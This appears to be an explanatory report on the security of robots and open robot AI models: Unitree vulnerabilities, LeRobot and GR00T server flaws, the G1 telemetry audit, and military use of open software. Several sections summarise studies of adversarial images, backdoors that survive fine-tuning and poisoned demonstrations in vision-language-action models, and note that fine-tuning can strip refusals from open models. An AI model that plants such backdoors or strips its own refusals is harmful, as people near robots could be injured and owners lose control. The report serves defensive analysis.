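If a manufacturer puts the same secret key in every robot, any buyer can extract it from their own unit and use it on everyone else's. An attacker can spend weeks studying one robot, perhaps a second-hand one, and apply the result to thousands. Giving each robot its own key limits the damage from a leak to one machine. This is practical on commercial robots, since Sabouri reports that Boston Dynamics does it for its four-legged Spot robots.

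Shared code is harder to avoid, because a manufacturer that uses one set-up program in four models saves work and can repair all four with one change. Until it makes that change, a mistake in the program affects all four models, even if every robot has its own key.

During wireless set-up, a new robot has to accept its first instructions from a nearby phone because it has no screen, network connection or registered owner. This is reasonable for the few minutes when the buyer is standing beside it. UniPwn was dangerous because the robots continued to accept instructions from nearby devices after set-up, when a visitor or someone in the street could be within Bluetooth range. A manufacturer could require a code printed on the robot, or allow new settings only for a short time after someone presses a button on it.

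The cloud service that exposed the G1 EDU checked that a request came from a registered account, which anyone could open for free, but not that the account belonged to the robot's owner. Computer security treats identifying a user and deciding what that user may do as separate checks. The Go1's tunnel service had a similar weakness, because a single key gave access to many customers' robots.

Robots from other manufacturers have had security flaws too. Darknavy took control of a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics, another Chinese company, in an hour. Sabouri also cites CVEs in machines from Ghost Robotics, the American maker of the four-legged Vision 60. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer whom Qiao interviewed, links such problems to who buys the robots. About 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and manufacturers often left remote login and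 low-level control switched on so that developers could work quickly. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before mass production.

Laboratories buy these robots for that access, so manufacturers can't simply remove it. But they can ship each robot with it switched off and let the owner turn it on with a password unique to that robot.

### Whether a compromise could spread from robot to robot

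Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable. They said an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and compromise them automatically, creating a network of hijacked machines.

Public tests have shown only that one robot can compromise another. At GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a compromised robot used a short-range wireless signal to infect another that had no network connection, according to OODAloop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Laflamme also tried spreading his attack between two G1 robots in one room. The tests did not show how far an infection would travel through a building, or whether it would work across different models and firmware versions.

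Official assessments are also more cautious than the researchers' own. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated UniPwn as not automatable. CISA gave the more serious Go2 flaw the same rating. The entries do not include its reasoning, and the UniPwn rating is hard to reconcile with the GEEKCon demonstration if that used the same flaw. But an attack that works only at close range is difficult to automate across thousands of robots in different cities.

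A worm keeps spreading only if each compromised robot compromises more than one other on average. Unitree shipped a few thousand humanoids worldwide in 2025, and a laboratory with a single G1 probably has no other vulnerable robot within 30 metres. The danger is greater at a trade fair, in a warehouse or on a campus where dozens of these robots work close together. It will also grow as more robots are sold, even if the software gets no worse.

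The attack that Laflamme spread between two robots also depended on Unitree's cloud, and the ownership check that Unitree added in July 2026 blocked that method for every robot at once. UniPwn did not need the cloud, so Unitree could stop it only by getting new firmware onto each robot. UniPwn can fairly be called "wormable", but nobody has demonstrated a worm spreading through a fleet.

### Attacks outside tests

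The public accounts of these flaws do not name anyone whose robot was hijacked outside a test. CISA's ratings for UniPwn (2025) and the Go2 flaw (February 2026) record only proofs of concept, meaning demonstrations that an attack works. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) cites an earlier survey that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

The closest thing to a report of a real attack is a statement about the Go1, in which Unitree said that hackers had used the key to change data and programs on "the user's machine", gaining control and access to video. Unitree named no victims and did not say how many there were. It may have been describing the researchers' work on their own robots, since it was responding to their publication and said it had reproduced the problem. The statement is too vague to confirm an attack on anyone else.

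Injuries are also weak evidence of hacking. Xu Zikai of Darknavy told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at a Beijing robot conference in August 2025. He did not attribute either incident to an attacker. Ordinary malfunctions can hurt people, and without good logs an investigator might be unable to tell a malfunction from a hijacking.

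The lack of known victims fits with the decoy study described earlier, which detected nobody looking for ROS robots. But it is weaker evidence against spying, because someone could have used the Go1 service to watch through a robot's camera without moving the robot, and the owner would have had little reason to notice. The service operated from October 2021 to March 2025.

### The 2025 audit of the G1's data transmissions

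A robot can send data out of the building even if no one has hacked it. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches published an audit of the data the G1 sends to its manufacturer, along with the shorter paper he wrote with Makris and Finisterre. They found that the robot connected to two remote servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected automatically if the connection dropped.

Because the G1 encrypts this traffic, the auditors recorded messages inside the robot, just before it encrypted them. In a ten-minute session on September 9, 2025, they captured messages of about 4.5 kilobytes that the robot sent every 300 seconds. These contained the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the state of its joints, a list of running services, and processor and memory load. The auditors found no request for consent and no way to opt out.

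The audit is much less convincing on audio and video. The longer report's summary lists audio and visual data among the information transmitted, but its sample message contains neither. According to the shorter paper, the auditors' limited inspection could not confirm that audio or video left the robot. The auditors did find that the G1 had microphones, cameras and software capable of streaming to the cloud.

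The traffic figures are also inconsistent. The longer report gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, or roughly 77 million bytes in ten minutes. But the total it reports for that period is 187,378 bytes, an average of only 2.5 kilobits per second. That is far too little for live video but more than ten times what two or three status messages would need, so the audit leaves most of the traffic unexplained. The total also excludes a separate connection for the robot's voice assistant.

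The G1 sent camera, microphone and laser-scanner data over its internal messaging system, DDS, without encryption, so anyone on the same local network could intercept it.

Alias Robotics, which conducted the audit, had a commercial interest in alarming conclusions because it develops an AI security tool. It used the tool in the audit and promotes it with the results in *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Security Analysis*. The longer report concludes that only such AI tools can defend against compromised humanoids. It also calls the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot, and says the robot has no hard-coded secrets despite reporting a fixed key in it. These problems don't undermine the captured messages, which are more reliable than the claims based on them.

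According to Humanoid Guide, Unitree disputed the audit and said that it does not collect private or sensitive data without authorisation. Unitree's *Privacy Policy* for the Go2 also requires the user's approval to collect personal information. This does not fully answer the auditors, who found no step at which a G1 user could give or refuse approval. The two sides may also define private data differently, since Unitree might not include joint temperatures. The auditors placed the servers in China, whereas Unitree had said in its Go1 statement that its update servers for robots abroad were outside the mainland.

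No independent audit has settled the dispute. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, warns that the direct evidence comes mainly from these two papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. The institute also notes that joint and movement data can be sensitive, because months of records can reveal a building's layout and the routines of people working there. The evidence supports the claim that one G1 regularly sent detailed status data to remote servers, but it doesn't establish that G1s send recordings of conversations to China.

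### When many owners run the same model on the same robot

Model developers have begun to recommend particular robots. Humanoid Guide reports that NVIDIA chose Unitree hardware for its GR00T reference platform, with the larger H2 Plus as a standard humanoid for research institutions. It also reports that a GR00T workflow for the G1 is available to download. OECD's *NVIDIA-Unitree Humanoid Robot Collaboration Sparks National Security Concerns in China* (2026) reports that the choice drew criticism in China, where people worried that technology and data would leak to the United States. This is the reverse of the concern about the G1's servers. The OECD recorded no actual harm.

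A shared platform lets laboratories repeat each other's experiments, and a model that works on one G1 has a good chance of working on another. But if most users of a VLA buy the same robot, a single firmware flaw can expose most of them, however well the model behaves.

An intruder with root access can replace the model's weights, as well as send false images and commands over an open channel. A checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed, helps a user confirm that a download is genuine, but it offers little protection afterwards if the program that checks it runs on the compromised computer. Keeping the model on a separate workstation protects the weights somewhat better, although the intruder would still control the robot's cameras and motors.

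A VLA could also make a hijacked robot more useful to an intruder. Someone who takes over a G1 today can operate it remotely or trigger its preprogrammed movements. If the owner has installed a capable VLA, the intruder might only have to type an instruction. Nobody has demonstrated this over a hijacked connection, and current models would fail at many tasks. Still, the model adds this risk, whereas the firmware flaw predates the release of the weights.

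Identical weights resemble the key that Unitree put in every robot, since anyone can study one copy and apply what they learn to the others. A manufacturer can fix the key problem by giving each robot its own, but a publisher of open weights can't do the equivalent because everyone downloads the same file. No protection should therefore depend on keeping the model's contents secret. Users fine-tune their copies to improve performance, which makes the copies differ but may leave a weakness in place. Unitree used its central control of the cloud to stop the G1 EDU attack, whereas a publisher that releases a corrected model has to rely on each user to install it.

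CIIRC recommends keeping a humanoid in an isolated part of the network, without direct internet access, and running its AI models on a nearby computer, which open weights make possible. Isolation would also block the transmissions that the G1 audit recorded. But an isolated robot cannot fetch firmware updates by itself, so somebody has to install security fixes by hand.

A publisher that recommends a robot can therefore recommend a safe way to connect it. The publisher's instructions could name the firmware version tested, list serious unfixed flaws, and explain how to run the model without connecting the robot to the internet. Its example software should create a new password or key for each installation. If the software came with a fixed one, every laboratory that followed the instructions would share it, as the owners of Unitree's robots did in 2025.

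## Weak points in downloaded robot models and the software that runs them

Even if a laboratory turns on SROS 2, gives its robot a unique key and keeps it off the internet, the robot still runs weights and supporting software downloaded from other people. The software can have ordinary flaws, which its developers can find and repair by reading and changing the code. Nobody can read the weights in the same way, so problems in them are harder to detect and fix.

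### Model files that can run code

Many Python programs have saved model weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what it holds, and Python runs them when it opens the file. An attacker can add other instructions, such as ones that install a program, and these run as soon as the user loads the model. The model may still work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

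The security company SecureLayer7 notes that Hugging Face created the safetensors format to solve this problem. A safetensors file contains the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, but no instructions, so opening it can't start a program. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), the company's robotics library saves even models trained across several graphics cards as a single safetensors file. A publisher of robot weights can avoid the file problem with almost no effort by releasing them only in this format.

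A safe format protects only the weights file. Users also need code that describes the model's structure and prepares the camera images. LeRobot 0.6.0 lets developers distribute a new model as an add-on package without submitting the code to Hugging Face. This gets new research to users faster, but anyone who installs such a package runs its author's code on a computer that may control a robot. The malicious ROS 2 package that Shen and colleagues tested took over their robot arm in the same way.

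### The LeRobot model server

The LeRobot library includes a remote model server for robots that can't carry a powerful graphics card. The paper *LeRobot* presents the library as a single package for everything from motor communication to data collection and model serving. The library has nearly 24,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026), a rough sign of how many developers follow it.

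NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) describes a flaw in every LeRobot version through 0.5.1. The model server and the robot's client exchanged messages in pickle format, sent them unencrypted, and did not check who was at the other end. An attacker who could reach the server over a network could therefore run any program on it. The client had the same weakness, so an attacker who compromised the server could also take over the computer next to the robot. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

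Saving the weights as safetensors did not help, because the danger was in the messages sent to the server. Like ROS 1, the server accepted messages from any computer that could reach it, as if that computer were the robot. The consequences were worse than for an exposed ROS robot, to which a stranger could send the kinds of message it expected. A stranger who reached a LeRobot server could run their own programs on it, and might use them to copy the training data or replace the weights.

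In an April 24 assessment reproduced in GCVE (2026), CISA knew of a proof of concept but recorded no real attack. It rated the flaw as automatable, unlike UniPwn, which makes sense because an attacker needs only a network connection and doesn't have to be within Bluetooth range. People who run the model and the robot's controls on one computer, without the server, aren't exposed to this attack.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face has repaired the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) gives a publication date of February 27. Two months later, OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) still reported that no patch was available. The technology site Doolpa (2026) wrote that a repair was due in version 0.6.0, which Hugging Face released on July 7. The release announcement mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this flaw. The NIST entry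 doesn't settle the question, because it dates from April, before 0.6.0 came out, and its text came from the security company VulnCheck.

According to SecureLayer7, the proposed fix replaces pickle with safetensors and JSON, a text format that also carries data without instructions. This would stop messages from running code, but it would not by itself make the server check who sent them. A stranger might still be able to send false camera images or request movements.

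Some users also have a reason not to upgrade. LeRobot 0.6.0 replaced NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 with N1.7, and according to the announcement, people who need N1.5 should stay on version 0.5.1, the last version that the NIST entry lists as affected. A laboratory that has fine-tuned N1.5 for its robot would have to adapt the new model or keep the old server, which it should at least run on an isolated computer. Publishers can avoid forcing this choice by patching old versions for as long as people use the models that depend on them.

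### NVIDIA's repeated repairs to GR00T

The software that NVIDIA publishes with GR00T had similar flaws, which NVIDIA has confirmed and patched. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) reproduces the company's first notice, from August 12, 2025. The flaw it describes affected all GR00T N1 code without a particular update (GCVE, 2025). *CVE-2025-23296* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 and warns that an attacker might run code, gain extra privileges, or read and alter data.

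The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to manufacturers, published more detail eight days later in two notices that refer to the same NVIDIA bulletin. *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a component that unpacked incoming data without checking it properly, which could let a remote attacker run code with root access. *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) describes a server function that gave access without checking identity.

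NVIDIA's first repair was probably incomplete. On August 21, the day after those notices appeared, someone reported another way around the identity check in the same function. Zero Day Initiative published the finding in December, after NVIDIA had issued a second update. Two more entries had appeared on November 18, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33183* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33184* (2025), each with a severity of 7.8. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T* (2025) lists patches for both and places one of the flaws in the same data-unpacking component as before.

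Reports differ on how much access an attacker needed. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA's Isaac-GROOT Robotics Platform Vulnerability Let Attackers Inject Malicious Codes* refers to authenticated attackers, and Cybersecurity Help refers to a local user for at least one of the November flaws. According to the Zero Day Initiative's December notice, attackers needed no authentication. These reports may be describing different flaws. The difference matters because far fewer people have accounts on a laboratory's computer than can reach its network.

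Releasing a model's weights changes who has to deal with these server flaws, though the flaws aren't evidence about whether the model itself is safe. If a company keeps its model on its own computers, its staff run and patch the server. If it publishes the weights, every laboratory that wants to serve the model remotely has to do this work. The repairs are at least simple to apply, since a laboratory can install corrected code and keep its fine-tuned model, but there is no equivalent patch for a problem in the weights.

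### How a misleading image differs from a backdoor

Someone who wants to make a VLA malfunction can attack its camera input or its training. In the first kind of attack, which researchers call adversarial, the attacker computes a pattern that exploits mistakes the model already makes, without changing the weights. In the example of the robot arm and the cup, a printed sheet on the table might make the arm reach in the wrong direction until someone removes the sheet.

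An attacker plants a backdoor during training. The owner could test the model on a thousand cups and see nothing wrong as long as the cue that triggers it is absent. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit an attacker who wants a particular result, because training can teach the model movements it would not otherwise make.

Some of the studies below count an attack as successful whenever the robot fails its task, while others count it only if the robot completes a movement that the attacker chose. Task failure is much easier to cause. It can be dangerous if the robot is carrying something heavy or sharp, but a high failure rate doesn't show that an attacker can control the robot's movements.

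### Misleading images and their transfer between models

Li and colleagues tested whether published attacks on one VLA would work on others. They rebuilt six attacks, most of which earlier researchers had tried only on OpenVLA, and ran them on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks.

Three attacks meant to make the robot fail did so in 94% to 100% of trials on OpenVLA and 39% to 55% on SpatialVLA. Only one of them could run on π0-fast, where it made the robot fail 25% of the time. The success rate of an attack through the wording of the instruction dropped even more sharply, from 79% on OpenVLA to 7% on SpatialVLA and zero on π0-fast. The researchers suggest that OpenVLA's simple way of encoding movements makes it easier to attack. Results on OpenVLA, the most studied model, are therefore a poor guide to the other models.

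The researchers also printed one of the misleading images and put it in front of a real Franka arm running π0-fast. The arm failed 42.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that the image caused the failures, because copies of the same model that the researchers had trained for their backdoor tests failed 40% of trials with no attack.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a physical robot. The team ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm and tried two tasks 50 times each, with and without a printed image in the scene. The image cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. The attacker sees only the start of the task and can't change the image afterwards, which is more realistic than the view of the whole task that earlier studies assumed.

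In simulation, the attack made OpenVLA fail 81% of trials on average. Compressing or blurring the camera images before the model received them made almost no difference, with failure rates of 79% and 80%. The attack also worked on a second model, Hume. The attack was weaker when the attacker saw very little of the task beforehand, and on short tasks where the robot had time to correct small errors.

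An attacker may not have the victim's exact model, so any decision about publishing weights depends partly on whether an attack developed on one model works on others. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, computed a misleading image with one version of OpenVLA and tested it in simulation on 11 other models. The average failure rate was 61.6%, compared with about 13% without the image and 37.5% for the best earlier attack.

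That average combines very different results. The table gives the averages for each family of models.

| Models tested | Failure without the image | Failure with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Three other versions of OpenVLA | 29% | almost 100% |
| Four versions of UniVLA | 5% | 74% |
| Four versions of CronusVLA | 8% | 21% |

The three other OpenVLA models differed from the attacker's copy mainly in the tasks they were fine-tuned on, much as two laboratories' copies would, and this difference did not protect them. CronusVLA resisted the attack much better, and one version of UniVLA failed only 25% of the time. When Fu and colleagues computed the image from recordings of real robots and tested it in simulation, the average failure rate across 12 models was 64%. The researchers did not test the image on a physical robot or try any defences.

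### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also built their own backdoor, which they counted as successful only if the robot completed a full sequence of movements that the attacker chose. They planted it by altering 4% of the training data. In simulation, the backdoor worked in 75% of trials on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π0-fast. Its lowest success rate was 28%, on the most varied tasks. On the Franka arm, it worked in half the trials.

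Several defences were tested, all with OpenVLA in simulation. Adding noise to the images or making small changes to the instructions left the attack's success rate at about 75%. Using a language model to screen the instructions for tampering reduced it to 55%. Adding a protective sentence to every instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then failed all its ordinary tasks too.

A laboratory can't rely on its own fine-tuning to erase a backdoor that a supplier trained into a downloaded model, because fine-tuning changes some parts of a model far less than others. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Inject Once Survive Later* (February 2026) by putting backdoors into OpenVLA, π0.5 and SpatialVLA, then fine-tuning each model on clean data as an unsuspecting user would. An earlier kind of backdoor mostly wore off, working 39% of the time in simulation after fine-tuning, but theirs still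 worked 91% of the time.

The rate on a real Franka arm was 79.8%, which measures how far the cue reduced the robot's success compared with an untampered model. The untampered model succeeded in only 29% of trials, while the backdoored one succeeded in 28% without the cue and about 5% with it. The cue made an already unreliable robot fail almost every time, but it did not make the arm complete a task for the attacker.

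Zhou and colleagues tested three defences in simulation. Strong image compression reduced the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 87.5%, noise reduced it to 91.5%, and resetting up to a fifth of the model's parts left it at 90%. A laboratory that suspected its model had a backdoor could not rely on any of these defences.

Some users don't fine-tune the models they download. LeRobot 0.6.0, for example, offers a version of MolmoAct2 that can run on the low-cost SO-100 and SO-101 arms without further training. When users skip fine-tuning, even a backdoor that it would have erased could remain.

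### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Robot models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. Laboratories share these recordings, and LeRobot makes it easy to collect more while a robot is working and to train models on them. Someone who added false demonstrations to a shared collection might affect the models trained on it without tampering with those models directly.

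Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, report the strongest result so far with a small share of false data. They altered 1% of the demonstrations for OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. When the cue was present, the simulated robots completed the attacker's task in 78% of trials on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method at the same share of altered data. Success on ordinary tasks fell by only 3.8 percentage points.

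The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 for a real AgileX arm, using 200 genuine demonstrations and two false ones for each of four tasks. When the cue was present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the cue, it completed its assigned task in 60% of trials, compared with 62.5% for an untampered model, a difference an owner would have trouble noticing.

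In Huang and colleagues' attack, the attacker supplies two bad recordings but also runs the fine-tuning, using a special procedure to make the false data count. A person who only contributes data can't do that, so the result doesn't show that two bad recordings in a public dataset are enough to take control of a robot. The earlier methods in their comparison used ordinary training on a mixture of genuine and false data, so they are a better guide to what a contributor could achieve. They rarely made the robot complete the attacker's task, but one of them made it fail its own task in about 80% of simulated trials, compared with 13% for untampered models. A contributor who can't take control of a robot may therefore still be able to disrupt it with a small amount of bad data.

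On OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, further training on clean data reduced how often the backdoor completed the attacker's task from 86% to 73%. Compression and blurring had similar effects. All these measures also made the robot slightly worse at ordinary tasks, so the backdoor may have failed more often partly because the robot was less capable.

Some published backdoors are less robust. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) rebuilt four earlier backdoors on SmolVLA, and two did not work. Their own physical demonstration followed a script instead of running a backdoored model.

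### How far the laboratory evidence goes

Most of these results come from simulation, where the lighting, camera position and objects vary less than in a real room. The four teams that attacked real robots used arms fixed to a tabletop, and none tested a walking humanoid. The attackers in these studies also had a lot of access, as the table shows.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Test on a real robot |
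|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, backdoor | Control of a share of the training data, with the researchers also running the training | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Full control of the model before release, but none over the user's fine-tuning | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Control of a few demonstrations and of the whole fine-tuning process | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Information from inside the victim's model, a short view of the robot at work, and a way to put an object in the scene | Yes |
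| Fu and colleagues | The weights of one model, which need not be the victim's, and a way to put an image in the camera's view | No |

A dishonest supplier could easily meet the requirements for a backdoor, but a passing criminal would find it hard. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and upload it as an improved version for a popular robot. The supplier would still need the cue to appear in front of the robot, although a common enough cue could appear by chance.

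None of these studies reports finding a tampered robot model in circulation, and researchers made every backdoored model they tested. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than the decoy results on ROS, because a decoy computer records everyone who contacts it, while a user could run a backdoored model for years without encountering the cue that triggers it. If the robot did misbehave, the owner would probably blame the model's ordinary unreliability, since several of the untampered models failed a third or more of their trials on real robot arms.

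That unreliability also limits what an attacker can gain today, because a backdoor can't make a robot do something skilful if the underlying model is clumsy. As models improve, attacks that steer them should work more consistently, and owners will have more reason to leave robots unattended.

### What attackers and defenders gain from open weights

An attacker who can download a model can take as long as they need to compute a misleading image and can test it privately. Wang and colleagues' attack depends on information from inside the model, which anyone can get when the weights are open. Keeping the weights private withholds that information, but Fu and colleagues' results suggest that this protects the model only partly, because an attacker can compute the image using a similar open model and it may also work on the private one.

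The marginal risk of publishing one more model therefore depends on what is already available. If a new VLA is closely related to an open one, attackers already have a good stand-in, so publishing it adds little to this danger. If its design is unusual, as CronusVLA's seems to be to an attacker working from OpenVLA, publishing it removes more protection. The gap between failure rates of 21% and nearly 100% roughly indicates how much an exact or closely related copy helps an attacker.

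Defenders benefit from the same access. Li and colleagues could compare three models because all three were available, and they found which ones were most fragile. Outsiders can test a downloaded model in thousands of simulated scenes before anyone runs it on a physical robot. They can also compare an altered copy with the original to see what changed. With a private model, only the company can make these checks, so customers have to trust that it does.

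So far, attackers have used this access more successfully than defenders. Filters such as compression, noise and blurring barely weakened the attacks. Searching for an unknown backdoor means guessing which of countless objects, words or situations might activate it. Open weights let more people look for backdoors, but the studies here don't show that anyone can reliably find one.

This makes the choice of supplier important. Downloading a model from the team that trained it avoids the risk that someone altered it afterwards, but the team may still have used bad data or acted dishonestly.

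### What signatures and provenance records prove

A publisher can sign a model so that users can check its origin. The publisher uses a private key to produce a digital signature for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A checksum on a download page is weaker, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the checksum too.

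Signing would protect users from a corrupted download or a tampered copy on another site, if they know whose key to expect. But a dishonest supplier can validly sign a model with its own key. In Zhou and colleagues' scenario, the attacker controls the model before release, so it could be released with an authentic signature. An honest publisher might also sign a model without knowing that it had learned from poisoned data. If someone steals the private key, users can no longer be sure that the publisher signed the model.

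A provenance record can also list the model that a developer started from, the datasets, the training code and the people who did the work. If researchers later discover false demonstrations in a dataset, users can find the models trained on it and stop using them. Without such records, a laboratory might not know that its robot was affected.

A signature on the record shows who wrote it and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true or complete. If the data and code were public, outsiders could try to check the record by repeating the training, but this is expensive for a large model and often does not produce exactly the same numbers. Even an accurate list of datasets would not reveal two false demonstrations among 202.

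Fine-tuning changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches, and the laboratory has to sign the new version and record which model it came from. Many robots will therefore run weights that the original publisher never signed. Linked records could trace each copy to its source, but if one record were missing, later users would not be able to confirm where their copy came from.

The software could do much of this work. LeRobot's cloud service can already train a model on a dataset and upload the result with one command, so it could create a record at the same time. The program that loads a model could check the signature and warn the user if it is missing. If these checks are optional and take extra effort, laboratories will probably skip them, as they seem to have done with SROS 2.

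## Deliberate misuse, and the pledges and licences against it

The protections described so far do not stop an owner who intends harm. Most of the public evidence about harmful uses comes from armies, and people disagree about whether an army that arms a robot is misusing it.

### An open-source autopilot in Ukraine's drone operation

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation “Spider's Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* counts 117 drones and four bases. The drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that began as a hobby project about 18 years earlier, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* and Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

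According to CSIS, people flew the drones remotely while ArduPilot kept them stable. Ukrainian sources put the damage at more than 40 aircraft, while *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) cites a US estimate of about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed. Even by the lower estimate, this was a major military use of software whose developers had promised to stay out of weapons work.

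ArduPilot's code of conduct (2018) tells its developers not to knowingly support the weaponization of vehicles that run the software. They may not alter the code for that purpose, or design, test or use armed vehicles running it, even when they are not representing the project. Maintainers can reject a contribution or ban the person who made it, but these penalties only affect contributors, and Ukraine's security service could download the software without contributing anything.

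ArduPilot co-creator Chris Anderson called it "crazy" that software launched from a basement had done this. Jason Short, another co-creator, wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome." In a thread on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the development team acknowledged that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The developer called such uses regrettable and wrote that the team could do little beyond refusing to support or advertise them.

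Others see nothing to regret. One participant in the same thread defended armed ArduPilot drones as a way to protect civilians. Amanda Brock, head of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, told Hamill that Russia would have used the bombers to kill Ukrainians. Brock compared restricting open source because of the attack to banning knives after a stabbing, but acknowledged that Russia could use ArduPilot too. So a publisher who considers Ukraine's use legitimate can't release the software to Ukraine alone.

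CSIS attributes the success of the operation, which took more than 18 months to plan, mainly to reconnaissance, organisation and logistics. A state agency with those resources could probably have found or written another autopilot. A small group without engineers would have fewer alternatives, so open software may make more difference to what it can do.

### Armed robots in military exercises

Both Chinese and American forces have put weapons on Unitree's four-legged robots. Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions and security risks, described the first four cases below in 2025. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the last.

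| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | US Marines tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher |
| May 2024 | Unitree B1 robots took part in simulated urban assaults during a joint exercise by China and Cambodia |
| April 2025 | A Chinese military video showed a Unitree Go2 firing a rifle at a target |
| July 2025 | A college in Chongqing showed a training exercise with two Unitree robots, one carrying a rifle and the other firing a rocket |
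| Mid-2026 | An armed version of Unitree's wheeled AS2-W appeared in joint drills in or near Mongolia |

All of these were tests, training or publicity, and analysts told Kharon that such robots probably have limited use in battle for now. In August 2026, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed footage of robot dogs with Chinese troops but did not name their maker.

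Claims about humanoids go well beyond the evidence. DW quotes a social media post that claimed China had deployed more than 10,000 robotic soldiers. In September 2026 Mongolia's public broadcaster, MNB, reported that Chinese military researchers were studying humanoids for urban combat and testing some as guards, but said there was no evidence of China's army using armed ones in real operations.

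Unitree has repeatedly denied involvement. After the exercise in Cambodia, it denied supplying the Chinese army, according to ThePrint (2024), which cites the Financial Times. In August 2025 it said third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies Into Military Suppliers*. It restated its civilian focus the next month while preparing to go public, according to Caixin's *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (2025).

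These denials may well be true. ThreatBeat argues that Unitree isn't really lying, because China's military can get civilian technology without a contract or the company's consent. Universities are one possible route, since Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. But Kharon did not establish how the army obtained the robots it used in exercises.

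Some armed robot dogs in Chinese footage aren't Unitree's. A subsidiary of a state-owned defence group makes the "robot wolves" that appeared in urban warfare drills in March 2026. Kharon connects Unitree to that subsidiary through a company that works with both, but a shared business partner is only weak evidence that Unitree supplied anything for the robot wolves.

The technology had military roots before any of these exercises. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) cites a former US defence official and three researchers who say that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military funded. Keeping civilian and military robotics apart would mean separating fields that have long shared money, people and designs.

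### Crime, harassment and staged demonstrations

There is much less evidence about private owners. Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, describes viral videos in which individuals strapped powerful guns to commercial legged robots, but does not report that these owners attacked anyone.

Well-documented cases of someone using a ROS robot, a Unitree machine or a downloaded VLA for harassment, secret filming or robbery seem to be rare. The crimes themselves may be rare. A phone is cheaper than a walking robot and much easier to hide, so most people who want to film someone secretly have no reason to buy a robot. But some cases may also go undocumented if police and journalists describe a machine without identifying its software, or if people never learn that a robot filmed them.

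Two alarming cases from 2026 were staged tests. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that researchers at the Black Hat security conference in August made a Unitree Go2 behave aggressively toward people. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that researchers at the IROS robotics conference in October showed a robot stabbing a stand-in for a human hand. Both tests involved an outsider making a robot act against its owner's wishes, so they are evidence about security failures but reveal little about how often owners misuse robots.

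### Why an owner can remove a model's refusals

A developer could try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Chatbots learn this from examples of such requests followed by refusals, which make them likely to refuse similar requests. This tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can change it. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open language models by fine-tuning them, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals.

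A company that hosts a model can also run a separate program that screens instructions. It can publish that program along with the weights, but the owner can run the model without it.

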